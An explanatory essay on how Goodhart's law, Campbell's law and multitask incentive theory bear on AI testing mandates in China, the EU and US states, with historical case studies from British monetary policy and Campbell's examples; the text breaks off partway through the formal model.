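# Multitask incentives, Campbell's law and Goodhart's law in mandatory AI testing

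## What AI testing mandates require and what they reward

An AI testing mandate is a legal duty to test an AI model, or a rule under which test results decide what the model's developer must or may do. China, the European Union and several US states have adopted such mandates since 2024. A test with legal consequences gives the developer a reason to work on what the test measures, and possibly to neglect what it leaves out. Social scientists described this effect decades ago. The psychologist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart each formulated a law about indicators that lose their value once people use them for decisions or control, and the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built a formal model of an agent who has several tasks but is rewarded for only some of them. How far these ideas apply to AI testing depends on the details of the mandates, which differ considerably.

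A company that wants to offer a new language model in the EU must notify the European Commission if training the model will take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved. It must do so without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The EU's AI Act presumes that such a model ranks with the most advanced, and the company then has extra duties to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company can dispute this presumption in its notification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the company learns of the decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Low scores on well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) would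 presumably help the company's argument, so for this purpose it benefits if its model does badly.

### Principals, agents and measured tasks

In economists' terms, a testing mandate creates a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The principal is the regulator, acting for the public, and the agent is the developer. The regulator wants the developer to release models that do little serious harm. That work includes screening training data, teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, probing it for failures, guarding it against theft, watching how people use it after release, and sometimes holding a release back. The measured tasks are those the regulator can observe well enough to reward or penalize. The unmeasured tasks also matter to the public, but nobody outside the company sees enough of them to attach rewards or penalties.

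When California's legislature passed its AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025, it acknowledged a gap between what officials can easily check and what safety depends on. The findings in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) state that the aim is more transparency, and add that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". An official can easily check whether a developer has published a document, but it is much harder to check whether the developer has taken due care.

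Incentive strength is how much the agent gains or loses per unit of measured performance, and it is rarely constant across the scale. Suppose a regulator requires a chatbot to score at least 90 percent to enter the market. One more point would let a developer at 89 percent enter the market but would bring a developer at 96 percent no further legal benefit.

A required score of this sort is a pass mark that the developer must reach before it may proceed, so it wants the model to do well on the test. A trigger creates the opposite incentive. It is a test result that brings new duties once the model reaches it, so the developer gains by staying below it, as the company in the EU example does. Other mandates set no score and require the developer to test, publish the results, or give an auditor access.

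### China's pass marks

China's testing rules have the most detailed numbers. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public there file with the authorities and submit a safety assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) sets out the method for that assessment. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released this technical document in February 2024, after a preliminary draft in October 2023. A national standard of the same name from the Standardization Administration of China, GB/T 45654-2025, has almost the same content and took effect on 1 November 2025.

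Both texts list 31 safety risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. The provider builds three banks of test questions and draws random samples from them.

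| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

With the smallest permitted samples, a model can pass even if it gives faulty answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, answers 15 of 300 questions it should refuse, and refuses 15 of 300 it should answer. The content bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the two political and discrimination groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The provider must also update the content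 bank and the bank of questions to refuse at least once a month.

The two refusal tests are designed to penalize opposite errors. The bank of questions that the model should answer covers China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. A cautious developer might prefer its model not to answer questions on these subjects. But a model that refused everything would do very well on the bank of forbidden questions and fail this one, while a model that answered everything would do the reverse. To pass both tests, the provider has to train the model to tell the two kinds of question apart.

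People must also check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. For an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, the threshold is 98 percent. Providers may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or "unhealthy" information.

These provisions are not all equally binding. The 2024 document lists the rates as requirements but words the size of the content bank as a recommendation. The main text of the 2025 standard contains the 5 percent limit for data sources, the 90 percent rate for generated content, and a general rule that the model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. An appendix marked "for reference" contains the bank sizes, the sample sizes, the 95 and 5 percent refusal rates, and the 96 and 98 percent rates for training data. Under that appendix, however,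 a provider complies on model outputs only if it obtains every expected result. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

Missing a required rate does not automatically end a filing. Under the 2024 document, a provider that falls short describes what it has tried and how it plans to meet the requirement, and the overall conclusion reads "partially met". The oversight department uses the document as a reference for judging the service but makes the decision itself, so the rates function as pass marks to the extent that officials treat them that way.

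The agent, here the AI provider, does much of the measuring. TC260 allows a provider to carry out the assessment in-house or hire an outside agency. A provider that does it in-house writes the questions, draws the sample and grades the answers. The company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the work must sign the in-house report. The 2025 standard also suggests that providers build a "safety risk test question bank", use it to optimise the model, and test again afterwards. This bank has a separate name and definition from the assessment banks.

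The 2024 document also contains a fairly pure example of an unmeasured task. Under its general provisions, providers are to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The list of 31 risks does not mention these dangers, and the document sets no question bank or required rate for them.

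### The EU's trigger

The AI Act places one set of duties on providers of every general-purpose model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks, and a stricter set on providers of models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

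For that second route the Commission must take into account the seven criteria of Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. They cover:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training computation
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
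- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users, and the number of registered end-users

The annex sets no weights for these criteria and no cut-off score for the benchmarks. The only number in Article 51 itself is the compute figure, which measures the computation used to train a model rather than how the model behaves. Behavioural tests become relevant when a provider disputes the presumption or when the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold. The Commission can also change the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators, so test scores could later have a more formal role.

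Recital 111 of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. A score that would have placed a model among the leaders one year may, two years later, support the argument that its capabilities are no longer high-impact.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* lists the duties that apply once a model is in this class. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. It can show compliance through an approved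 code of practice. Providers of open-source models in this class lose the Act's exemptions from paperwork. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test models that meet a classification trigger, but it sets no score the models must reach. A developer's interest in low results is strongest before its model is classified. But customers tend to want a capable model, so the legal incentive to score low may be weaker than the commercial incentive to score high.

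### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Several developers also set triggers of their own, in documents called safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping to build a weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has them. Each of these capability thresholds is a trigger in the same sense as the EU's.

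California gave these thresholds legal force in SB 53. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which may be tiered, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, a compute threshold defines a frontier model, annual revenue above $500 million makes its developer a large one, and a catastrophic risk is one of serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

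The developer chooses the threshold, designs the test and runs it. The law then holds the developer to the outcome. If the promised safeguards are expensive or would delay a release, the developer prefers a result below its threshold. It also has some say over that threshold, whereas a provider has none over the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### Duties to test, disclose and submit to audit

Most requirements in the American state laws involve no threshold. MultiState describes SB 53 as largely a transparency law. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A model card, which many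 developers already publish with a new model, can satisfy the requirement, and the developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. As it implements the law, California can still choose how detailed the frameworks must be. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That pace of change is also an argument against writing a fixed score into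 a statute.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same template as California's law. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Illinois enacted in July 2026, does too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions, thresholds and structure closely track those of the other two states. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summary lists the topics that a large developer's framework must address: risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations, and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. The developer must update the framework every year.

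Illinois is the first state to require large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance annually (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act also regulates the auditor's access, the keeping of records and the publication of results. The auditor measures compliance, not how dangerous a model is. A developer can improve its compliance by doing more of what it promised or by promising less, within whatever minimum the statute sets for a framework.

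No US federal law imposes a testing mandate on frontier AI developers. The main proposal for one is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would bar developers of the most advanced systems from deploying them unless they take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Congress has not enacted it, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November 2026, Ziosi wrote that the federal government was still grappling with the questions that California had begun to answer.

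The table below lists the mandates and the result that each gives a developer reason to want. The last column is based only on legal consequences, not on customers, investors or reputation.

| Mandate | What is tested | What the result decides | Result the developer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: TC260-003 (2024), GB/T 45654-2025 | Samples of training data, answers and refusals | Whether the assessment filed with the authorities shows compliance | High: at or above each required rate, with few wrongful refusals |
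| EU AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | Training compute; capabilities, including benchmark results | Whether the systemic-risk duties apply | Low: below the most advanced models |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks, including through adversarial testing | Which risks the provider must mitigate; no score set | Few risks that need costly mitigation |
| Developers' own capability thresholds, binding under SB 53 | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Whether the developer must apply the safeguards it promised | Low: below its own threshold |
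| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act, disclosure duties | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own assessment | What the developer must publish; no score set | Low assessed risk, with complete documents |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Compliance, by an independent auditor | What the audit report records | A finding of full compliance |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill, not law) | Advanced systems, in a federal programme | Taking part would be a condition of deployment | Findings of low risk |

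## Case histories: how Goodhart and Campbell reached their laws

Charles Goodhart and Donald Campbell arrived at their laws independently, from very different evidence. Goodhart worked at the Bank of England, where he had helped to estimate an equation that the Bank relied on when it changed its policy in 1971. The equation failed within about two years. Campbell wanted governments to evaluate their programmes by experiment, and he collected examples of what happened when police departments, schools and armies judged people by a number. Goodhart's claim is about a statistical relationship that stops holding. Campbell also claimed that using a number in this way damages the work it is meant to measure.

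### The equation behind the reform of 1971

From 1939 to 1971 the British authorities limited lending by the main banks through direct controls, with few interruptions. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that officials at the Bank of England came to think that the controls made banking inefficient, and that they worked less well over time because borrowers and lenders found ways to deal with each other outside the controlled banks. But to give up the controls, the Bank needed another way to restrain the growth of money and credit.

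Interest rates could do the job only if the demand for money was predictable. This demand is the amount people and firms want to hold in cash and bank deposits, given their incomes and what they could earn on other assets. The Radcliffe Report, the result of an official inquiry, had denied in 1959 that money and spending moved together in any stable way, and most economists at the Bank agreed.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) assumed the opposite. After Britain devalued the pound in 1967, it needed the IMF's support. The IMF agreed objectives for output, prices and the trade balance with the government, then used a demand-for-money equation to work out how much money the public would want to hold. It subtracted the money likely to flow in from abroad and set the remainder as a ceiling on the growth of domestic credit.

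The Bank asked Goodhart, who had joined it on a two-year secondment in 1968, to estimate such an equation for Britain. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money*, published the results in the Bank's quarterly bulletin in 1970. A simple equation of this type is:

log M = a + b log Y − c r

M is the quantity of money, Y is national income in current prices, and r is the interest rate on other assets. Economists estimate a, b and c from past data. The minus sign means that people hold less money when other assets pay more. The relationship looked quite stable for narrow money (M1, mostly cash and current accounts) and for broad money (M3, which adds interest-bearing deposits). The Bank preferred M3 as its main gauge, largely because officials could trace changes in it to different kinds of credit.

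With a stable equation and a clear interest-rate effect, officials could calculate how far rates had to rise to bring M down to the level they wanted, and would no longer need to tell banks how much to lend. The Bank made this argument to the Treasury, where officials feared that removing the controls would cause a credit explosion. The Treasury gave way after long discussions, held mainly in 1970. In September 1971 the Bank introduced Competition and Credit Control, a reform that replaced the lending ceilings with a common rule for all banks. Each had to hold reserve assets, such as Treasury bills, worth at least 12.5 percent of its eligible liabilities (essentially the sterling funds it had available to lend).

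### Why the equation failed

Bank lending to the private sector grew by 33 percent in 1973 and M3 by 28 percent, according to the Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982). Banks' base rates reached 13 percent that year, yet M3 grew far faster than the old equation predicted from incomes and interest rates. M1 grew by less than 6 percent, and its equation still held.

Critics blamed a monetary policy that was too lax. Goodhart accepts that policy was far too weak in hindsight, but he attributes much of the equation's failure to the reform itself. Once the ceilings had gone, banks competed for large deposits by offering rates close to those in the money market. A saver who chooses between a deposit and a Treasury bill looks at the gap between what the two pay. If d is the interest rate on deposits, a better equation would have been:

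log M = a + b log Y − c (r − d)

As long as deposit rates were low and slow to move, r alone was a good substitute for the gap. Suppose people reduce their money holdings by 2 percent for each percentage point by which other assets out-earn deposits. If market rates rise by five points and deposit rates don't change, holdings fall by about 10 percent. If banks raise their deposit rates by five points too, the gap stays the same and holdings don't fall. This is a simplified version of Goodhart's explanation, but it accounts for the difference between the two aggregates, since banks competed on interest mainly for the deposits that only M3 included.

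Some borrowers inflated M3 further through what bankers called round tripping. Overdraft rates followed base rates, which banks adjusted slowly, while rates on large deposits could change quickly. So at times a company with good credit could borrow on overdraft at, say, 12 percent and deposit the money at 13 percent. If it did this with £1 million, M3 rose by £1 million even though the company had not earned or spent anything more.

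The Bank's attempts to slow M3 may have made the problem worse. It ordered banks to place special deposits with it, which started at 1 percent of eligible liabilities in December 1972 and reached 5 percent a year later. This pushed their reserve assets down towards the 12.5 percent minimum. Most banks responded by bidding for more deposits to buy more reserve assets, rather than by lending less, and those deposits counted towards M3.

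The old relationship had depended on how banks competed for deposits, and the reform changed how they competed. No one was trying to make M3 look large. The government published no target for it until 1976, and an individual bank gained nothing from a higher national total.

### The corset

The next control did give each bank a direct interest in a measured figure. Towards the end of 1973 the prime minister, Edward Heath, was trying to hold down inflation with an incomes policy, but rising interest rates were adding to business costs. The Bank was told to slow the growth of money without raising rates further. Goodhart wrote a note on whether to limit loans or deposits, and whether to limit their level or their growth. He and John Fforde, the Bank's executive director for domestic monetary policy, preferred a limit on the growth of interest-bearing deposits. The Bank announced one on 17 December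 1973 as the supplementary special deposits scheme, which one of Goodhart's colleagues named the corset.

The Bank of England took each institution's average interest-bearing liabilities in the last three months of 1973 as a base and allowed them to grow by 8 percent over the first six months. A bank that exceeded the limit had to deposit part of the excess with the Bank, interest-free. The share was 5 percent for the first percentage point of excess growth, 25 percent for the next two points, and 50 percent beyond that. At the top rate, a bank that took in £100 at 13 percent could lend at most £50 of it, so it had to charge about 26 percent on the loan to cover the interest it owed. The Bank widened the bands in November 1974. It suspended the scheme in February 1975, then revived it for about nine months from November 1976 and for two years from June 1978.

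The scheme largely restrained the figure it penalized. The Bank of England concluded that the scheme had mostly contained the growth of large deposits, and Goodhart recalls that M3 slowed rapidly after the first activation. But the controls also encouraged what the Bank called disintermediation, in which people conduct what is essentially banking business off banks' balance sheets.

Bank bills were one way to do this. A company that needed credit drew up a bill, a tradable claim to payment at a later date, and a bank guaranteed the payment. The company raised its money by selling the bill to an investor outside the banking system, who then held a short-term asset backed by a bank's promise, much like a deposit. The transaction did not count under the corset because the bank had neither made a loan nor taken a deposit. Officials called bills held outside the banks the bill leak.

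After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, British residents could also deposit with banks abroad and borrow from them. The Bank ended the corset the following June.

It is hard to tell how much credit the corset prevented and how much it moved elsewhere. The Bank thought that diversion had partly offset the effect on the recorded figures. It also suspected that the announcement had encouraged investors to buy government bonds, which would have reduced the money supply by another route. The corset was also first activated as the property boom ended, when borrowing might have slowed anyway.

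### Goodhart's remark of 1975 and the Lucas critique

In 1975 the Reserve Bank of Australia invited Goodhart to a conference in Sydney. In his paper, which he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), he called Britain's experience with the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". Similar equations had failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. He noticed that the failure was nearly always worst for the aggregate the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

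This observation led Goodhart to joke in a footnote about "Goodhart's Law": any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". When he quoted the law in 1997, he left out "tend to" and wrote that the regularity "will collapse", which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the more cautious wording as the original.

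Luck alone would not explain the pattern Goodhart reports. In *Goodhart's law*, a reference entry he wrote decades later, he explains that each country tended to choose the aggregate whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. Some of that stability was probably due to chance, so the chosen aggregate was likely to do less well afterward. But chance would only bring it back into line with the others, and Goodhart reports that it did worse than they did. However, he doesn't say how many countries or aggregates he considered, and he says the remark rested on "limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis.

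The American economist Robert Lucas gave a deeper analysis in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. He argued that many statistical relationships reflect the choices people made under the policies of the time. If the policy changes, people may choose differently, so economists cannot use the old relationship to predict what the new policy will do.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, uses wedding rings to illustrate the problem. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, more loosely, with births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

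Steele considers Goodhart's law the more pessimistic of the two, since Lucas offered a solution. Economists can still forecast the effects of a new policy if they build their models on relationships that the policy does not alter and include people's likely reactions. In the British case, the equation with the gap between r and d would have come closer to this, because savers may have responded to the gap in the same way before and after 1971, even though banks had changed what they paid. If a test score went with safe behaviour in AI models built before anyone had a stake in the score, it may not do so once people have one.

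Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and goes further in one respect. Lucas considered how people respond to the authorities. Goodhart adds that the authorities also respond to their own targets, and "often feel an incentive to show that their targets are met". They can do this by changing their own conduct or by choosing not to intervene when they see a regulated firm manipulating the result. In principal-agent terms, the principal may not want to know that the measure has failed. An AI regulator would be in this position if it had told the public that a system with the required score is safe.

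### Campbell's two laws

Campbell stated his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a long paper on how to find out whether social programmes work. In a short section near the end on the "corrupting effect of quantitative indicators", he proposes two "pessimistic laws", which he limits, at least for the moment, to the United States. The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that greater use also makes the indicator more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it mostly anecdotal.

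Chicago provided an example of the first law. Voting there had elaborate precautions against fraud, while the census had only a few, easily evaded ones. Yet people trusted the census more than the vote counts, and Campbell thought they were right. People had constantly tried to corrupt the vote because it decided who got jobs, money and power, but until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

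Campbell's police example illustrates both laws. He relied on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who had studied police work in the 1960s. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. The simplest way to raise it was to leave a complaint unrecorded, or to record it only after solving the crime. Outsiders could hardly check, since nobody else kept a record of the complaints.

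Plea bargaining gave police a more elaborate way to raise the clearance rate. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, with a larger reduction the more he confessed to. Skolnick believed many of these confessions were false, in which case the clearance rate overstated how many crimes the police had solved.

Campbell's clearest case came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school. The contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. They were caught teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. They replied that they had raised scores on that test, which was the goal set by the contract. Most people considered teaching the answers scandalous, but opinion was still divided on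 whether a contractor could properly drill pupils on similar questions from other tests.

Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators of what pupils knew when teachers aimed at general competence. Once the scores became the goal, he argued, they measured that knowledge less accurately and the teaching suffered too. Later researchers have tested this claim with much larger sets of school records.

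He also described shorter cases from government offices, schools and Soviet industry. For the Soviet ones he drew on studies from the 1950s.

| Who was judged | Measure | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of an employment office | Cases handled | Held quick, ineffective interviews |
| Staff of an employment office | People placed in jobs | Concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected people who most needed help |
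| Police during President Nixon's campaign against crime | Recorded crime | Left crimes out of the records or classed them as less serious |
| Remedial education programmes, according to rumour | Gain between a first and a second test | Gave the first test in a way that kept scores low |
| Soviet factories | Money value of output | Made a single product to avoid stopping to retool |
| Soviet factories | Weight of output | Made the heaviest items, such as the largest nails |
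| Soviet factories | Number of items | Made the easiest items, such as the smallest nails |

The Soviet figures could be accurate. A factory that reported a hundred tonnes of nails might really have made that many, but weight no longer indicated how useful the output was. Production had also become worse, because factories made too many unneeded goods and too few of the ones people wanted. The remedial programmes had an incentive to get low scores on the first test, much as a developer does when a high result would trigger new duties.

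The most serious of Campbell's examples concerns the Vietnam War. Early estimates of enemy casualties were implausibly high and impossible to verify, so the US military began to count only the bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to judge individual units, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside military aims such as control of territory. In guerrilla warfare it was often unclear who was a combatant. Campbell linked the pressure for bodies to the massacre of civilians at My Lai, in which Lieutenant William Calley took part. This is perhaps the hardest of his causal claims to test, because many other factors could have contributed to the killings.

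### Campbell's remedies

Campbell still supported measurement. He expected the problem to grow as quantitative evaluation spread, so he wanted researchers to study how people had uncovered corruption in the past and build those methods into new systems. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator had discovered what the contractors were doing. In a later contract in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as the watchdog. Neither the evaluator nor the union would have earned more from higher scores, at least under the contractors' payment terms.

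Campbell also recommended studying indicators that had resisted distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. Like many others, he expected that several imperfect indicators together would be harder to corrupt than one. But he acknowledged that V. F. Ridgway, who had written in 1956 about the harmful effects of performance measures, doubted this.

Elsewhere in the paper, Campbell argued that evaluators should judge policies, not the individuals who carry them out. He considered this morally right, but also practical, because administrators and clients can sabotage an evaluation and he expected them to try if their careers depended on it. He also wanted evaluators to systematically collect the opinions of staff, clients and local observers. If these contradicted the numbers, evaluators should treat the numbers as suspect until they understood why.

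### Who came first, and how Strathern's version spread

Jeff Rodamar argues that Campbell deserves the credit that usually goes to Goodhart. Manheim (2020) cites him in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* and also puts Campbell first, with Goodhart reaching his law later and independently. Manheim and Garrabrant more cautiously call Campbell's precedence arguable.

The dates do not settle whether Campbell or Goodhart was first. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, more than half a year before Goodhart's remark in Sydney, but the Dartmouth edition appeared only in December 1976. Many later authors cite a journal reprint, Campbell (1979). Goodhart was first if the Dartmouth edition decides the matter, but if the talk counts, the answer depends on how much of the later text it contained. Campbell's thinking on the subject was older than either date, since he credits his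 own 1971 work for the paper's comparison between social indicators and votes.

Others saw the effect before Goodhart and Campbell did. Ridgway's essay appeared in 1956, and the Soviet studies that Campbell used are about as old. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a review of such failures across several fields, describes them as "discovered and rediscovered". In one of its cases, people in Hanoi released rats that had lost their value when a rat-control programme ended, and the city's rat population surged.

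The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, she was referring to examination performance. Her sentence is short and applies to almost anything, which probably helped it spread under Goodhart's name.

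It also leaves out much of what the two men claimed. Goodhart was concerned with what happens to a relationship between two quantities, such as M3 and national income, when a government relies on it for control. In FORRT's definition, which is even further from his claim, Goodhart observed that measurement in itself changes behaviour. The M1 equation is a counterexample from his own evidence, because the Bank measured M1 throughout and M1's relationship with incomes and interest rates survived.

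According to Campbell's law, the more an indicator is used in decisions, the more it is corrupted. Researchers can test this by comparing places where much depends on an indicator with places where little does. In Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, a measure is either a target or not, and either good or not. She also leaves out Campbell's second law, which concerns the damage to the work itself.

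That omission matters because a measure can fail without much harm to the work. Round tripping made M3 a worse guide to the economy, but the company that borrowed and redeposited £1 million had changed little else. In the employment office, staff could count their placements correctly while the people who most needed help went without it. The first kind of failure leaves a regulator misinformed, but the second may leave the public worse off than if there had been no target. To show such harm, researchers need evidence about the work as well as the score.

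### The limits of case histories

Case histories are good evidence that a mechanism exists and of how it works. We know who taught to the test in Texarkana, what they stood to gain and how they did it. We also know how the bill leak worked, including the type of contract that kept the credit off the banks' books. Someone designing a new measure can check whether it could be gamed in the same ways, including some that few people would have guessed in advance, such as police offering burglars shorter sentences to improve their figures.

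These cases are much weaker evidence of how often indicators become distorted. Most became known because something went wrong, and people rarely write about an indicator that works well for decades. Campbell's own exceptions also count against a strict reading of his law. He considered the cost-of-living index relatively immune to distortion, even though it was already a regular part of political decisions when he wrote. One possible reason is that a statistical agency collects the prices, and the people who gain or lose from the index have little control over its figures. In contrast, the Texarkana contractors taught the pupils whose scores determined the contractors' pay, and the police kept the crime records on which others judged them.

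The cases also provide little evidence of how large the distortions were. M3 grew by 28 percent in 1973, but Goodhart does not divide that growth between round tripping, competition for deposits and the boom. Campbell does not say how much the Texarkana pupils learned apart from the answers. They may have learned enough to make the contract worthwhile despite the cheating.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the target. Lending might have surged in 1972 and 1973 even under the old ceilings, and some police departments probably kept poor records before anyone judged them by clearance rates. Campbell argued in the same paper that observing events as they naturally unfold is a poor basis for conclusions about cause, because the places that adopt a programme usually differ from those that do not. He preferred to assign programmes at random, but none of the examples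 he gave for his two laws came from an experiment that had assigned some people to work under a target and others without one.

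## Theory: the Holmström–Milgrom multitask model

Campbell's and Goodhart's cases show that a target can do harm, but they don't establish when it will. A formal model can state the conditions. The best-known one grew out of the question of why so many people earn a fixed wage.

The standard theory of incentives in the 1980s assumed that an agent had a single task. Tying pay to results makes the agent work harder, but results also depend on luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay to bear it. The employer should therefore tie only part of the agent's pay to results, and a smaller part if luck matters a lot. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) observed that fixed wages are common even where output is easy to measure, although the theory implies they should be rare there. For example, commercial construction contracts often reward builders for finishing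 on time, but home remodelling contracts seldom do, even though delays are frequent and can badly disrupt the owner's life.

Holmström and Milgrom's explanation is that most agents have several tasks, or one task with several sides. Their example is the dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their students' success. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking, and good writing and speaking, and to drill the narrow basic skills that standardized exams cover. The opponents thought a fixed wage would be better than pay based on the few parts of achievement that a school can measure.

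The management scholar Steven Kerr had made a similar point in 1975, without mathematics. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which he updated twenty years later, Kerr (1995) wrote that people and animals look for what earns a reward and do it, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". His examples include politics, the army, medicine, orphanages and universities. In the survey *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) picks out two main causes of this folly from Kerr's essay: a fascination with simple, quantifiable standards, and too much emphasis on the visible parts of a job. Gibbons adds later cases, including one at the food company Heinz, where division managers received a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. They shifted the dates of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady growth, at some cost to the firm.

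Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward system can be a sensible way to do so. The standard theory could not settle the disagreement because, as Gibbons admits, a model with one task cannot represent rewarding A while hoping for B.

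### Effort, benefit and pay

In the multitask model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task. With two tasks, the efforts are t1 and t2, written together as t. They produce a benefit B(t) for the principal and a private cost C(t) for the agent, both measured in money.

The principal cannot see effort directly. For each task it sees a signal, x = t + ε, in which ε is random noise with variance σ². A larger variance means worse measurement, and an infinite one means that the principal cannot measure the task at all. If only task 1 has a usable signal, the agent's pay is

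w = a·x1 + b

Here b is a fixed amount and a is the incentive strength.

Because x1 is noisy, the pay is uncertain. A risk-averse agent would accept a certain sum somewhat smaller than the expected pay, and the difference is called the risk premium. In this model it equals ½·r·σ²·a², where r is the agent's aversion to risk. If the principal doubles a, the swings in pay double and the premium quadruples.

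What the contract is worth to the agent is expected pay minus private cost minus the risk premium. What it is worth to the principal is the benefit minus expected pay. When the two are added together, pay cancels out, and the joint surplus is

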